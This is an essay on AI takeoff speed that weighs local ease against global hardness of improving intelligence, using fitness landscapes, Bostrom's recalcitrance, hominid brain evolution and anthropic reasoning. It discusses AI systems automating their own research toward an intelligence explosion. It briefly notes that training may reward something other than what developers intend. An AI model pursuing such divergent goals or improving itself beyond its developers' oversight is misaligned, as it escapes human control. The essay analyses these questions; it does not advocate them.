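# Local ease and global hardness of intelligence, and what they imply for AI takeoff speed

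## What local ease and global hardness mean, and why takeoff speed depends on them

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Scenarios range from minutes to centuries. Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to improve intelligence. The word "hard" can mislead here, because a problem can be easy to make progress on from one starting point and still be hard in general.

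A climber in fog stands on a long, even slope in a large mountain range, where every uphill step gains height. Anyone who watched only her would wrongly conclude that gaining height is easy everywhere, when most of the range is flat ground and low hills. A second climber, dropped at a random spot, would walk uphill for a few minutes and get stuck on top of a small hill, since every direction from there leads down. The highest peak is behind a gorge that nobody can cross on foot, so even the first climber will end on the summit of her own mountain.

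The geneticist Sewall Wright brought this picture into biology as the fitness landscape, a map from each possible genome to its reproductive success. Natural selection pushes a population uphill. *How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress?* describes how selection then locks the population on the nearest peak, because any step away leads down. Gains also tend to shrink on the way up. *How far can you go?*, a study of protein evolution, takes this as evidence that the peaks are somewhat rounded.

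The same picture applies to things other than genomes. A design space is the set of all possible designs of some kind (genomes, algorithms, AI systems), with similar designs lying close together. Such spaces are enormous. A gene of 1,000 letters, about the average for a bacterium, is one of roughly 10^602 possible sequences of that length. Local ease holds at a given design if feasible changes to it keep producing improvements, and the easy stretch is the part of the space where this continues. Global hardness means that no feasible search finds a good design from an arbitrary start, or reaches the best designs from the current one. What is feasible depends on who is searching. Evolution mostly makes small changes to what exists, whereas an engineer can replace a whole component, so an engineer may cross in one step a gap that evolution cannot.

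Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, proved that local ease and global hardness can coexist in a model of how long a population takes to find a gene sequence with a new function. In the simplest version, a target region surrounds one ideal sequence, and all sequences outside the region are equally fit, so selection does not guide the search. Two random sequences in a four-letter alphabet differ at about three quarters of their positions. Once a population drifts closer to the ideal sequence than that, more of the possible mutations lead away from it than towards it, so random mutation tends to carry the population back out. If the target region is narrower than this threshold, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the gene, even for a population that starts a few steps from the region's edge. Running many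 independent searches in parallel does not solve this problem when they start far away.

Evolution can find a target efficiently if it repeatedly restarts the search nearby. Gene duplication could allow this by continually producing fresh copies that are a small, fixed number of mutations from the target. Most copies would mutate away from it, but with high probability one would reach it after a number of attempts that grows only as a power of the gene's length. On this account, evolution can solve a new problem efficiently if it has already solved a similar one. The model makes a strong assumption that fitness is flat away from the target. In practice, a partly working gene is sometimes useful, and selection can then favor mutations that improve it. Chatterjee and colleagues also found exponential search times for some landscapes with broad slopes, but their theorems do not cover every landscape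 or establish which kind intelligence has.

### Three meanings of "intelligence is hard"

People who call intelligence hard may mean that a working design takes a great deal of search to find from scratch. That can be the design's only difficulty. Suppose someone types random characters to find a program that adds two numbers. There are about 10^99 strings of fifty keyboard characters and very few of them add, so the search would never finish. Yet addition itself is easy. The method children learn at school takes a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, whatever the digits are. Once the program exists, each additional identical computer running it adds the same capacity. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a blog post, conjectures something similar about minds. It splits human intelligence into a "hard" module, which no feasible search finds and which evolution found by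 luck, and an "easy" module that selection then improved quickly.

Others mean that each further gain takes more work than the last. Sorting a list is hard only in this sense. A student can write a working sorting program in an afternoon, and merge sort, a standard method, sorts any list of *n* items in at most about *n* log *n* steps. But each doubling of a good program's speed is harder than the last, because there is less inefficiency left to remove. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour as the easy discoveries ran out.

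The remaining meaning concerns the problems that an intelligent system has to solve, rather than the system's own design. Planning, proving theorems and scheduling all include problems that are very hard in the worst case. One well-known hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A program that always goes to the nearest unvisited city needs only a few lines. A few more lines can improve the route by uncrossing it wherever it crosses itself, which always shortens the trip on a flat map. Both the first program and the improvement are easy to write, even though the problem is a textbook example of difficulty. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that programs have solved tours of up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Eliminating the last fraction of a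 percent can take an enormous amount of computation, but would make little practical difference to a delivery company.

Worst-case hardness is the amount of computation needed for the hardest inputs of a given size, which may be far more than typical inputs need. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard, in the worst case, as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. A quick method for any one NP-hard problem would therefore give a quick method for all those checkable problems, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists. For the travelling salesman problem, the best general algorithms take roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* cities, or about 10^30 steps for a hundred cities. Researchers have nevertheless solved a tour of 85,900 cities, which shows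 how far real maps can be from the worst case. An NP-hard problem does not necessarily need exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm for 3-SAT, the prototypical NP-hard problem. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

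Several writers have inferred limits on AI from such facts. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026) holds that complexity theory is a sturdier basis for thinking about AI than the undefined word "intelligence". Nathan Myhrvold, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reasoned that because some mathematical problems will always challenge computers, people who can work on them need not fear running out of work. The essay replies that chess and Go are computationally hard in this way, yet machines beat everyone at both. The theorems concern exact answers to the worst inputs, but an AI can outdo people with approximate answers to ordinary ones. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts it in a passage the essay cites, an AI needs better rules of thumb than ours, not a general solution to NP-hard problems.

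This reply seems right, since a theorem about how the resources needed grow as inputs grow without limit implies little about any one level of ability, human or somewhat above. But it does not resolve the other two difficulties. We cannot infer from a machine's skill at Go how many resources the next better machine will need.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's relation

The idea that AI could take over its own improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

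Good's argument relies on a step he did not spell out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the process has to repeat, with one system designing a second, the second a third, and so on. Good's premises imply the first redesign, but they don't establish how large each improvement will be, how long it will take, or after how many rounds the improvements will stop. A machine could surpass every human designer and still find no further improvement within its resources. An explosion therefore requires a series of further improvements that are easy for the machine to make, as well as a clever machine.

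Current writers use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for accelerating AI progress that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Chan and colleagues apply it only when years of advances are compressed into months or less. An intelligence explosion is one route to a fast takeoff, but a company could also produce a sudden jump by buying far more computers, without AI doing any research. AI systems could also accelerate their own progress but start so slowly that the whole takeoff lasts decades.

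The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the matter into a relation that much of the later debate has used:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that human researchers and the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists Bostrom's three takeoff speeds: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, because optimization power would rise once AI reached human level, while recalcitrance would probably fall or hold steady.

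Effort would rise most steeply after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. The summary gives an example of how far an ordinary technology company is from that point. Suppose Google made its search 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company would save 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. AI developers are no longer in that position. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

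Recalcitrance is harder to predict. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, so the relation can help us think about takeoff but cannot tell us when it will happen. Benthall then shows how much the outcome depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system's optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel, and intelligence rises by about the same amount each year, without an explosion. Benthall suggests that recalcitrance might well grow this way if a system makes the easiest discoveries first and then has to search for increasingly difficult ones.

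The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a gloomier result, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of effort, and that a mind of intelligence *N* supplies *N* units per round. An AI of intelligence 2 then has 2 units to spend and can design a mind of intelligence 1.41, only about 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam concluded that runaway growth would fail. But the calculation assumes that the AI has to design a mind from nothing, when it could start from its own design. If it only has to supply the difference in effort, 2 units take it from 2 to about 2.45, and each later round adds a little under 0.5 to its intelligence. This is steady growth of the kind Benthall describes, not an explosion.

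Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance have held up better than others. One was that a human-level AI could easily improve by reading the whole internet; another was that its owners could buy more hardware. *Superintelligence 6* raises the objection that developers would probably have used up both advantages on the way to human level. This has largely happened with reading. AI developers have trained their systems on internet text for years, and Chan and colleagues report that, on present trends, the supply will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. Recalcitrance may not be high now, since developers have turned to other sources, including problems in mathematics and programming where a system can check its own attempts. But the dwindling supply of text does show that an easy gain at one level of capability is little evidence of easy gains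 at higher levels.

### Cost of entry, rate of gain and length

Recalcitrance describes how hard it is to improve a system from its current level. A forecast of takeoff also needs to account for how that difficulty changes as intelligence increases, which is mostly covered by three questions: how hard was it to reach the range where improvement is easy, how fast do gains come within that range, and how far does it extend? The last two have close counterparts in the research literature on AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) examines how fast progress would become and how much of it there would be before the explosion fizzled out. The difficulty of reaching the easy range gets less attention in that paper, which starts from AI that has already automated AI research.

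If the easy stretch is hard to reach but long, progress starts late and then goes fast and far. Some people read the human evolutionary record this way. An observer during the long search would reasonably have expected more failure, and would have been wrong. If the stretch is easy to reach but short, progress starts early, moves fast and soon stops, so an observer who extrapolated from the early gains would have expected too much. The stretch can also be both hard to reach and short, which would mean a long wait for a modest rise. During the wait, nobody could tell this case from the one that ends in a large takeoff. Decades of disappointing AI research were therefore evidence about how hard the stretch was to reach, but only weak evidence about how far progress would go after that.

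How fast AI improves and how long the improvement lasts can also vary independently. If ability doubles every month in one line of AI research but only twice, and once a year for twenty years in another, the first is far ahead after two months, with a fourfold gain, but has stopped improving. The second ends up about a millionfold above where it began. Ord expects any explosive growth to stop eventually, perhaps by flattening into an S-shaped curve, but adds that a plateau many orders of magnitude above the start would still leave room for an enormous rise. The dispute over intelligence explosions is largely about how long gains can continue, since both sides can accept that they are coming quickly now. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contrasts Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that self-improvement could lead to an explosion,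 with critics such as François Chollet, who argue that diminishing returns or other basic constraints prevent one.

All of this depends on how gains are measured. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports the objection that growth that looks exponential on one scale looks linear on another. It favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is sensible but hard to quantify. Many recent models avoid this difficulty by measuring how efficiently an AI system uses computation. Ord calls what these models describe an "efficiency explosion", because the system does the same work with less computation and need not become more intelligent. Evidence that efficiency stays easy to improve for a long time may therefore not apply to ability, although AI systems that can do research with less computation could also work on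 improving ability.

An intelligence explosion would itself make larger searches feasible. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. A thousandfold increase in effort reaches about 32 times as far if the effort required grows as the square of the distance, but only ten steps further if it doubles with every step. So a workforce of that size could make a moderately hard search easy but would make little progress on an exponentially hard one, unless the AI systems also found a better way to search.

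## From apes to humans: a large gain in a short time

Human evolution is the only known case of a search raising general intelligence from an ape's level to a person's. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years without building anything like a civilization, and then one line of apes went from making stone tools to landing on the Moon in a few million years. People who expect a fast takeoff often argue that if natural selection, which has no foresight, could improve ape brains so much in so little time, then improving minds in this range cannot be very hard, and engineers should find it easier still.

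### The hominid record

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Generation Length* reports an earlier date, 7 to 8 million years ago, which agrees better with the fossils. It also gives the average age of chimpanzee parents as 24.6 years. At about 25 years per generation, the human line has gone through 220,000 to 320,000 generations since the split.

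The two species are genetically close, though how close depends on the measure. Where their DNA aligns, a little over 1% of the letters differ. But Yoo and colleagues sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost without gaps and found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome does not align one-to-one with another's. Much of that is repetitive DNA that changes quickly, and some of it reflects the limits of the alignment method. The difference in genes is smaller. At least 99% of human genes have a counterpart in each of the other apes, and each species differs from humans by slightly more than 1,000 genes gained, duplicated or lost. Researchers have linked a few human-only genes, such as *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, to the evolution of the frontal cortex, but nobody knows how many of the differences matter for intelligence.

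Brain volume changed much more. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives about 350 ml for the earliest hominids (the species on the human side of the split) and a mean of 1,499 ml for *Homo sapiens* in the late Old Stone Age. Most of this fourfold increase came in the last three million years. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils covering that period. The average rise was 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, or about 13 standard deviations in all. At that pace brain volume doubles every 1.7 million years. Yet Gingerich infers from the same series that the typical change from one generation to the next was about 0.15 standard deviations up or down, much as in living animals. Steps of that size, all upward, would have produced the whole increase in about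 ninety generations, a little over 2,000 years. So brain size could have risen far faster if selection had steadily favored it and bodies could have sustained the larger brains.

Researchers disagree about whether brain size grew steadily or in bursts. Gingerich finds two bursts of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago, each after a long plateau. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, accounted for body size and found gradual growth within each species, faster in the later ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* supports the view that growth was uneven. The disagreement matters less for takeoff than it might seem, because neither pattern shows growth tapering off as brains got bigger, except for a slight shrinkage at the end.

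The extra volume seems to be mostly more of the same tissue. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted cells and found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to what one would expect in an ordinary primate brain of that size. But volume is only a rough guide to ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, no larger than an ape's.

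### Yudkowsky's argument from returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used this record to estimate returns, meaning how much intelligence each extra bit of optimization adds. He begins with the weakness of natural selection. A mutation with a fitness advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, that takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. Many mutations can spread at once, but a mutation that helps only in the presence of another has to wait until the other is common. Since the split from chimpanzees, there has been time for about 300 such mutations to spread one after another. The difference between our brains and theirs is therefore unlikely to be a very long chain of changes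 that each build on the last. This fits the anatomy of the human brain, which Yudkowsky describes as a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex and, no doubt, many small adjustments.

Yudkowsky then considers the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little to the animal or extra neurons added little to its thinking, the brain should shrink and free the energy for other organs. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better brain design made additional neurons more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. He also notes that the path from *Australopithecus* to humans did not require a hundred times as much brain, which counts against theories in which each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. The inference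 about brain design is the weaker of the two, because a richer diet would also have let brains grow without any improvement in their design. Still, brains that use so much energy would not have lasted unless the extra tissue benefited the animal.

By Yudkowsky's figures, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. The main claim is that the second step did not take ten times as long as the first. But these are three named points on a continuous record, and nobody has measured how much cleverer hominids became between them. Yudkowsky admits to some hand-waving here, and says that tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes look to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress.

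A more awkward possibility is that selection on brains became far more intense as hominids came to depend on their intelligence. A short interval could then contain an enormous amount of optimization, and returns might have been falling all along. Yudkowsky uses the formulas above to answer that if each new mutation had brought a much smaller advantage than earlier ones, it would probably have died out, and any that survived would have spread much more slowly, so brain evolution would have nearly stopped. This puts a lower limit on how much each mutation increased the number of offspring, but not on how much it increased intelligence. Yudkowsky himself notes that if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny gain in ability can bring a large gain in offspring.

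He also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with us, just as many species are poisonous and none is far more poisonous than the rest. This argument is less convincing, because the leading hominids did have close competitors for most of their history. Neanderthals, for example, had brains at least as large as ours and lived until about 40,000 years ago. The gap looks so wide today partly because these competitors died out. Still, hominids as a group left the other apes far behind.

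Luck could also make a hard step look easy, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely to have distorted the hominid part of the story. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock usually takes far longer than that, the few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock on average, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. Similarly, if evolution passed several steps that each usually take far longer than the time available, those steps should be spread across the billions of years of life on Earth, so one is unlikely to fall within the few million years since *Australopithecus*. This argument does not show that the earlier steps, up to the first apes, were easy.

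Yudkowsky expects improvement to be easier for engineers, who can cross gaps that stop evolution. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, for example, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, because few of the intermediate forms are useful. An AI could also use its gains to improve itself further, as Good imagined.

### A change in what selection favored

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Chimpanzees do not live by making technology, doing science or building up culture, so selection did little to improve those abilities in them. It would not be surprising if simple changes to a chimpanzee made it much better at them. Once these abilities began to help individuals survive and reproduce, selection could improve them quickly. Selection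 also does not favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. It acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know even when their group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, always aim for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

Suppose a bicycle factory gets its first order for wheelchairs after forty years in business, and its wheelchair output jumps from zero to hundreds a week. The jump happens because the orders changed. A factory that had made both products from the beginning would not have had such a jump.

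Christiano's reply is about suddenness, and it depends on local ease. If simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at technology, then much better designs lay close to the chimpanzee design. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that since evolution moves only by small steps, a rapid rise in ability suggests that some small changes in design bring large gains, whatever selection was favoring at the time. The essay treats this as weak evidence for abrupt progress in AI. It also questions whether AI researchers aim at intelligence directly, since they mostly work with narrow proxies for it. A commenter replies that selection for general intelligence may have begun very late, and that progress from then on could have been continuous and merely fast by evolutionary standards. The skulls fit that reply reasonably well, as even the bursts of growth in Gingerich's series lasted half a million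 years or more.

Ngo tested Christiano's reply by asking whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. He gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If Christiano's reply requires both, and the two are independent, it has about a 15% chance of being right. Ngo moved only a little towards very fast takeoff. He considered the estimates very rough and the dispute a small part of what bears on takeoff speed.

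The first question depends on why chimpanzees have so little language, imitation or teaching despite their good general and social skills. Ngo assigns a 45% probability to Christiano's kind of explanation, that selection did not directly favor these abilities. Language, for example, needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the speaker may be lying. But chimpanzees evolved other kinds of altruistic behavior despite similar obstacles.

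He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is not much use to an animal with weaker skills in other areas. If each learner copies a technique correctly 90% of the time, it survives about ten links in a chain of learners, and at 95% it survives about twenty. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, although techniques might arrive one at a time because some are easier to copy than others. He gives the last 15% to the possibility that cultural skills, such as an infant's ability to pick up a language, are too complex for an animal with those weaker skills to evolve. If either explanation is right, the jump is a feature of the design space, and developers who aim at usefulness could also encounter one.

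On the second question, Ngo recalls that most AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critique *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how much culture could do for them. He thinks oversights are more likely with modern AI because an automatic training process determines most of a system's details and developers understand the result poorly. The process may also reward something slightly different from what they want. If someone then finds a simple idea only after computing power has grown, it could cause a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

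Readers of the post objected that simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed, since humans evolved. Ngo explained that he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. A more serious objection was that Christiano's argument does not require developers to be cleverer than evolution. Evolution was not selecting for culture, whereas developers do select for usefulness, so even clumsy developers should make steady progress.

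This seems right when a small amount of an ability is already somewhat useful. It fails if the ability is useless below some threshold, because developers who test for usefulness will see no reason to pursue it until they cross that threshold. Ngo mentions a reason such thresholds may matter less for AI than for animals. People can do the parts of a job that an AI system cannot, so a system with uneven abilities is already useful, whereas an animal has to do everything its survival requires.

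### Brains or accumulated knowledge

Humans made their most dramatic gains without a jump in brain size. Gingerich's last phase of brain growth ended about 10,000 years ago, and brains have shrunk slightly since. Writing, science and industry all came later, as the stock of knowledge and the number of people adding to it grew.

Yudkowsky treats this as a serious objection. The more of the difference between humans and chimpanzees we credit to writing or larger populations, the less we can credit to better brains. Accumulating knowledge may also be a threshold that a species crosses only once, in which case an AI somewhat smarter than us would not get the same gain again. He replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also suspects that humans are barely over the threshold. AI systems could copy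 themselves and pass on whole skills, which people cannot do, but the first small amount of sharing might matter far more than any later improvement. As a counterexample, he cites the printing press, which seems to have done more for civilization than writing or speech had, though so much else changed in the same centuries that it is hard to know how much of the gain came from printing.

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have not acquired anything like full language. Something in the brain had to change first. But if that change was mainly in the ability to learn from others, an individual human may be less far above an individual ape than achievements like the Moon landings suggest. A small genetic change would still have made a large gain possible, which is a kind of local ease, but most of the gain would have come from thousands of generations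 adding to what earlier ones had learned. AI systems trained on human writing have already had much of that benefit, and would need new discoveries, or much better sharing among themselves, to get more.

### The genome as code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes rejects the comparison between evolution and AI development altogether. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a person. The analogy has three parts: an automatic search runs, the search does most of the design of a mind, and the finished mind can then think without the search. All three were true of evolution and the human brain, but Byrnes expects at least one to be false of AGI.

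He prefers to compare the genome with the code that programmers write for a learning system. A human lifetime of learning then corresponds to training the system, and an adult's thinking to running the trained system. In this comparison, programmers take the place of evolution. When people borrow from nature, they have usually done the design work themselves. The builders of wing-flapping machines, for example, studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of random machines. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms.

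Byrnes thinks there is a good reason for this. Automatic search works best for things that are very complicated but take little computing time to run, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, which makes blind trial and error very slow, while the principles behind the algorithm are simple enough for a person to work out. Early humans may also have been held back because they had no reason to share ideas until others listened, or to listen until others shared. Programmers avoid this problem because they can give a system a library of books on its first day.

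The line between what people design and what training finds is less clear than this suggests. Byrnes grants that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, does a sort of learning of its own as it processes a text, though he doubts this kind of learning is enough for AGI. Ngo worries about oversights because training, rather than the programmer, decides so much. But Byrnes is surely right that the number of generations evolution needed for an improvement is a poor guide to how many years of research the same improvement would take. AI systems that do AI research are also more like his programmers than like natural selection, since they can study a design and change it on purpose.

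If the genome is like code, the hominid record is still evidence that fairly small changes to a learning algorithm can make a large difference to what it eventually learns. Evolution changed the ape genome, left most of the brain's architecture as it was, and produced a far more capable learner. This evidence doesn't establish how hard such changes are to find.

### Above the human level

The evidence for local ease between apes and humans is fairly good. Evolution, which can make only small, blind changes, kept producing improvements for millions of years, and nothing in the fossils suggests that these improvements were running out as brains approached their present size. This evidence does not cover intelligence above the human level, because the fossil record includes nothing smarter than us.

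Human brains may have stopped growing for several reasons, so the end of growth does not show that further gains in intelligence had become hard. Larger heads make birth more dangerous, but a limit set by the human pelvis would not apply to a computer. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit was tight, since people with unusually large heads can be born safely and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He allows that extra intelligence may have stopped leading to more children, or that extra brain tissue may have stopped adding much intelligence. Only the second of these would suggest that AI developers will face a similar obstacle, and we cannot tell from skulls which explanation is right.

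Yudkowsky also gives positive reasons to think that minds better than ours are possible. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests that the brain is far from an ideal design. Von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without a brain twice the size. And there is no known reason why improvement should become much harder at exactly the human level. These are good reasons, but they don't show how much work each further improvement would take, or whether we could reach such minds by small steps from the designs we have.

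Evolution has also had very little time to go further. About 400 generations have passed since farming began, fewer than half of the 875 that a mutation with a 3% advantage needs to spread through a population in Yudkowsky's example. Once people could accumulate knowledge, they built civilization before natural selection could change their brains much more. We would therefore be at about our present level of intelligence whether further gains stayed easy far beyond it or became hard just above it.

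## How likely evolution was to produce intelligence at all

The evolution of humans from apes began with brains that had already been evolving for more than half a billion years. If that earlier evolution needed little luck, intelligence may be easy to find even from a very simple start. If it needed a lot, almost no search ever reaches the point from which evolving human intelligence is easy.

### The argument from evolution

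Several writers have argued that human evolution shows that human-level AI is feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, so we can probably produce it too, and before long.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument that people can build AI because evolution produced intelligence. In one, evolution's success through blind search shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers should be able to solve it by some method of their own. In the other, engineers repeat the search by simulating evolution on very fast computers. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution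 to produce.

The version about engineers' own methods also assumes that engineers can match evolution, and there is some reason to think they can. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilization. He suggests treating how hard something is for evolution as an upper limit on how hard it is for us. But this limit is useful only if we know roughly where it lies, and we can't infer that merely from the fact that we evolved.

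### What every observer sees

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities for how easily evolution produces intelligence. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. In both cases, every civilization that looks into its past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can only observe situations that contain observers.

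The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, explained the effect with an example. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and the owner wants to know whether mice or rats are responsible. He sets a trap and catches a mouse. The trap is too small to catch a rat, so the mouse is not evidence against rats. Similarly, we cannot infer from life on Earth whether life is common, because the first planet we examined had to be one with life on it.

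The bias does not affect everything that evolved. Bats navigate by sonar, and people would exist whether or not bats did. Shulman points out that if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet. Its presence is therefore evidence that sonar is not so hard to evolve. Human intelligence does not give us the same kind of evidence about its own difficulty.

### Two ways to reason from our own existence

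Philosophers have not settled what we should infer from the fact that we exist, and how much the selection effect hides depends on the answer. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You know this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

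Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all the people God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

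Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so you should start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Your room number then favors heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

The two assumptions give very different answers about evolution. If we reason as random members of the group of evolved intelligent beings, our existence favors neither easy nor hard evolution, since every member of that group evolved. If we add the self-indication assumption, easy evolution becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the hard alternative, because it would produce that many times more planets with beings like us. Biological evidence favoring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference to this result.

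Self-indication would thus rescue the argument from evolution with almost no need for fossil evidence. But it has consequences that are hard to accept. Anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, object that it would also support any bizarre theory that posited enough observers.

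Self-indication also does not favor the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilizations would appear as late in their planet's life as ours did, and an older civilization might have colonized Earth before humans existed. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with odds like one in 10^1000. Anyone who thinks the answer should depend more on what we find on Earth has to set self-indication aside and look for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

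### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence evolved at least once, but not that any of them evolved twice. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, is therefore good evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. From that start, octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some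 sense of number and recognize themselves in mirrors. Knowing about these animals, and not only about humans, makes it much less likely that learning or tool use took extraordinary luck to evolve.

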